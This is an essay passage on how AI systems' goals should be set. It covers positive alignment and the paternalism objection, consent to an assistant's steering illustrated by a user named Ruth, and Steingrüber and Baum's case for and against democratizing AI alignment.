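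Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them (*Positive Alignment*, 2026). They compare this change to the rise of positive psychology, which began to study good lives after psychologists had concentrated on illness for decades. In the research they draw on, flourishing includes health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships. This looks like an objective list, and a company that optimised everyone's life for it would invite accusations of paternalism.

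Laukkonen and colleagues raise the charge themselves and answer that users and communities should decide what the system aims at. One person may want an assistant that does as she says, and another may want one that supports her long-term development. If Ruth asks her assistant to steer her towards the workbench in the evenings, the steering carries out her own decision, which it would not do if a company had decided that she should spend more time there.

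Consent matters here and is probably the best reply to the paternalism objection in any of these proposals, but it is unclear how long consent lasts. Suppose Ruth signs up on a Sunday and on Friday night tells the assistant to forget the workbench and find her the feud. Obeying would give her little help with temptation, but refusing would hold her to a wish she no longer has. She could say in advance which she wants, as people do when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes, but then the builders would have to decide whether she may cancel that instruction.

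Judging by how rarely people use the buttons on YouTube, most people will probably never choose, so they will get the default. And if a school, a church or a family defines flourishing for the assistant, a member who disagrees with that definition will get guidance she didn't choose.

### Putting it to a vote

Perhaps everyone an AI affects should decide together. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare this with leaving the decision to experts on ethics, and are cautious about both. RLHF is a technique for putting standards into a model, and a company can use it whether the public or a few philosophers chose those standards. The paper therefore rejects the common impression that RLHF is already democratic because it uses many people's judgments.

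One argument for democracy is that people know best what is good for them, which is also the first argument for following clicks. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument needs more work. Experts may well have biases that harm groups they don't belong to, but people also sometimes appear to vote against their own interests, and defenders of democracy have to explain those cases.

Another argument relies on the wisdom of crowds and uses a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options. A majority of three voters then picks it about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 picks it about 2% of the time. The theorem therefore supports following the majority only if people are more likely to be right than wrong and don't copy one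 another's mistakes. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, but many people turn to democracy because they doubt that one exists or that anyone could recognise it.

Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. If nobody can prove which values are right, imposing one set on everybody needs some other justification, and giving everyone a say might provide it. The argument favours democracy only if an AI's standards can coerce its users, this coercion is illegitimate without a vote, a vote can make it legitimate, and experts have no way to do the same.

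The first condition depends partly on the market. If Ruth dislikes how one chatbot talks to her about her sister and can easily use another, it is hard to say that the first chatbot coerces her. She has a much stronger complaint if one company's chatbot is built into her job, her bank and her doctor's surgery. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against monopoly, as well as a mix of expert judgment and public participation.

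A vote wouldn't remove paternalism. A majority that bans flattering chatbots for everyone's own good is as paternalistic as a company that does so, even if it has a better right to decide. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in mixed procedures. In one that Steingrüber and Baum describe, the public names the considerations that an AI should weigh, and experts can add any they think are missing or veto some of the public's. If most people listed "tell me what I want to hear", the experts would have to decide whether to veto it.
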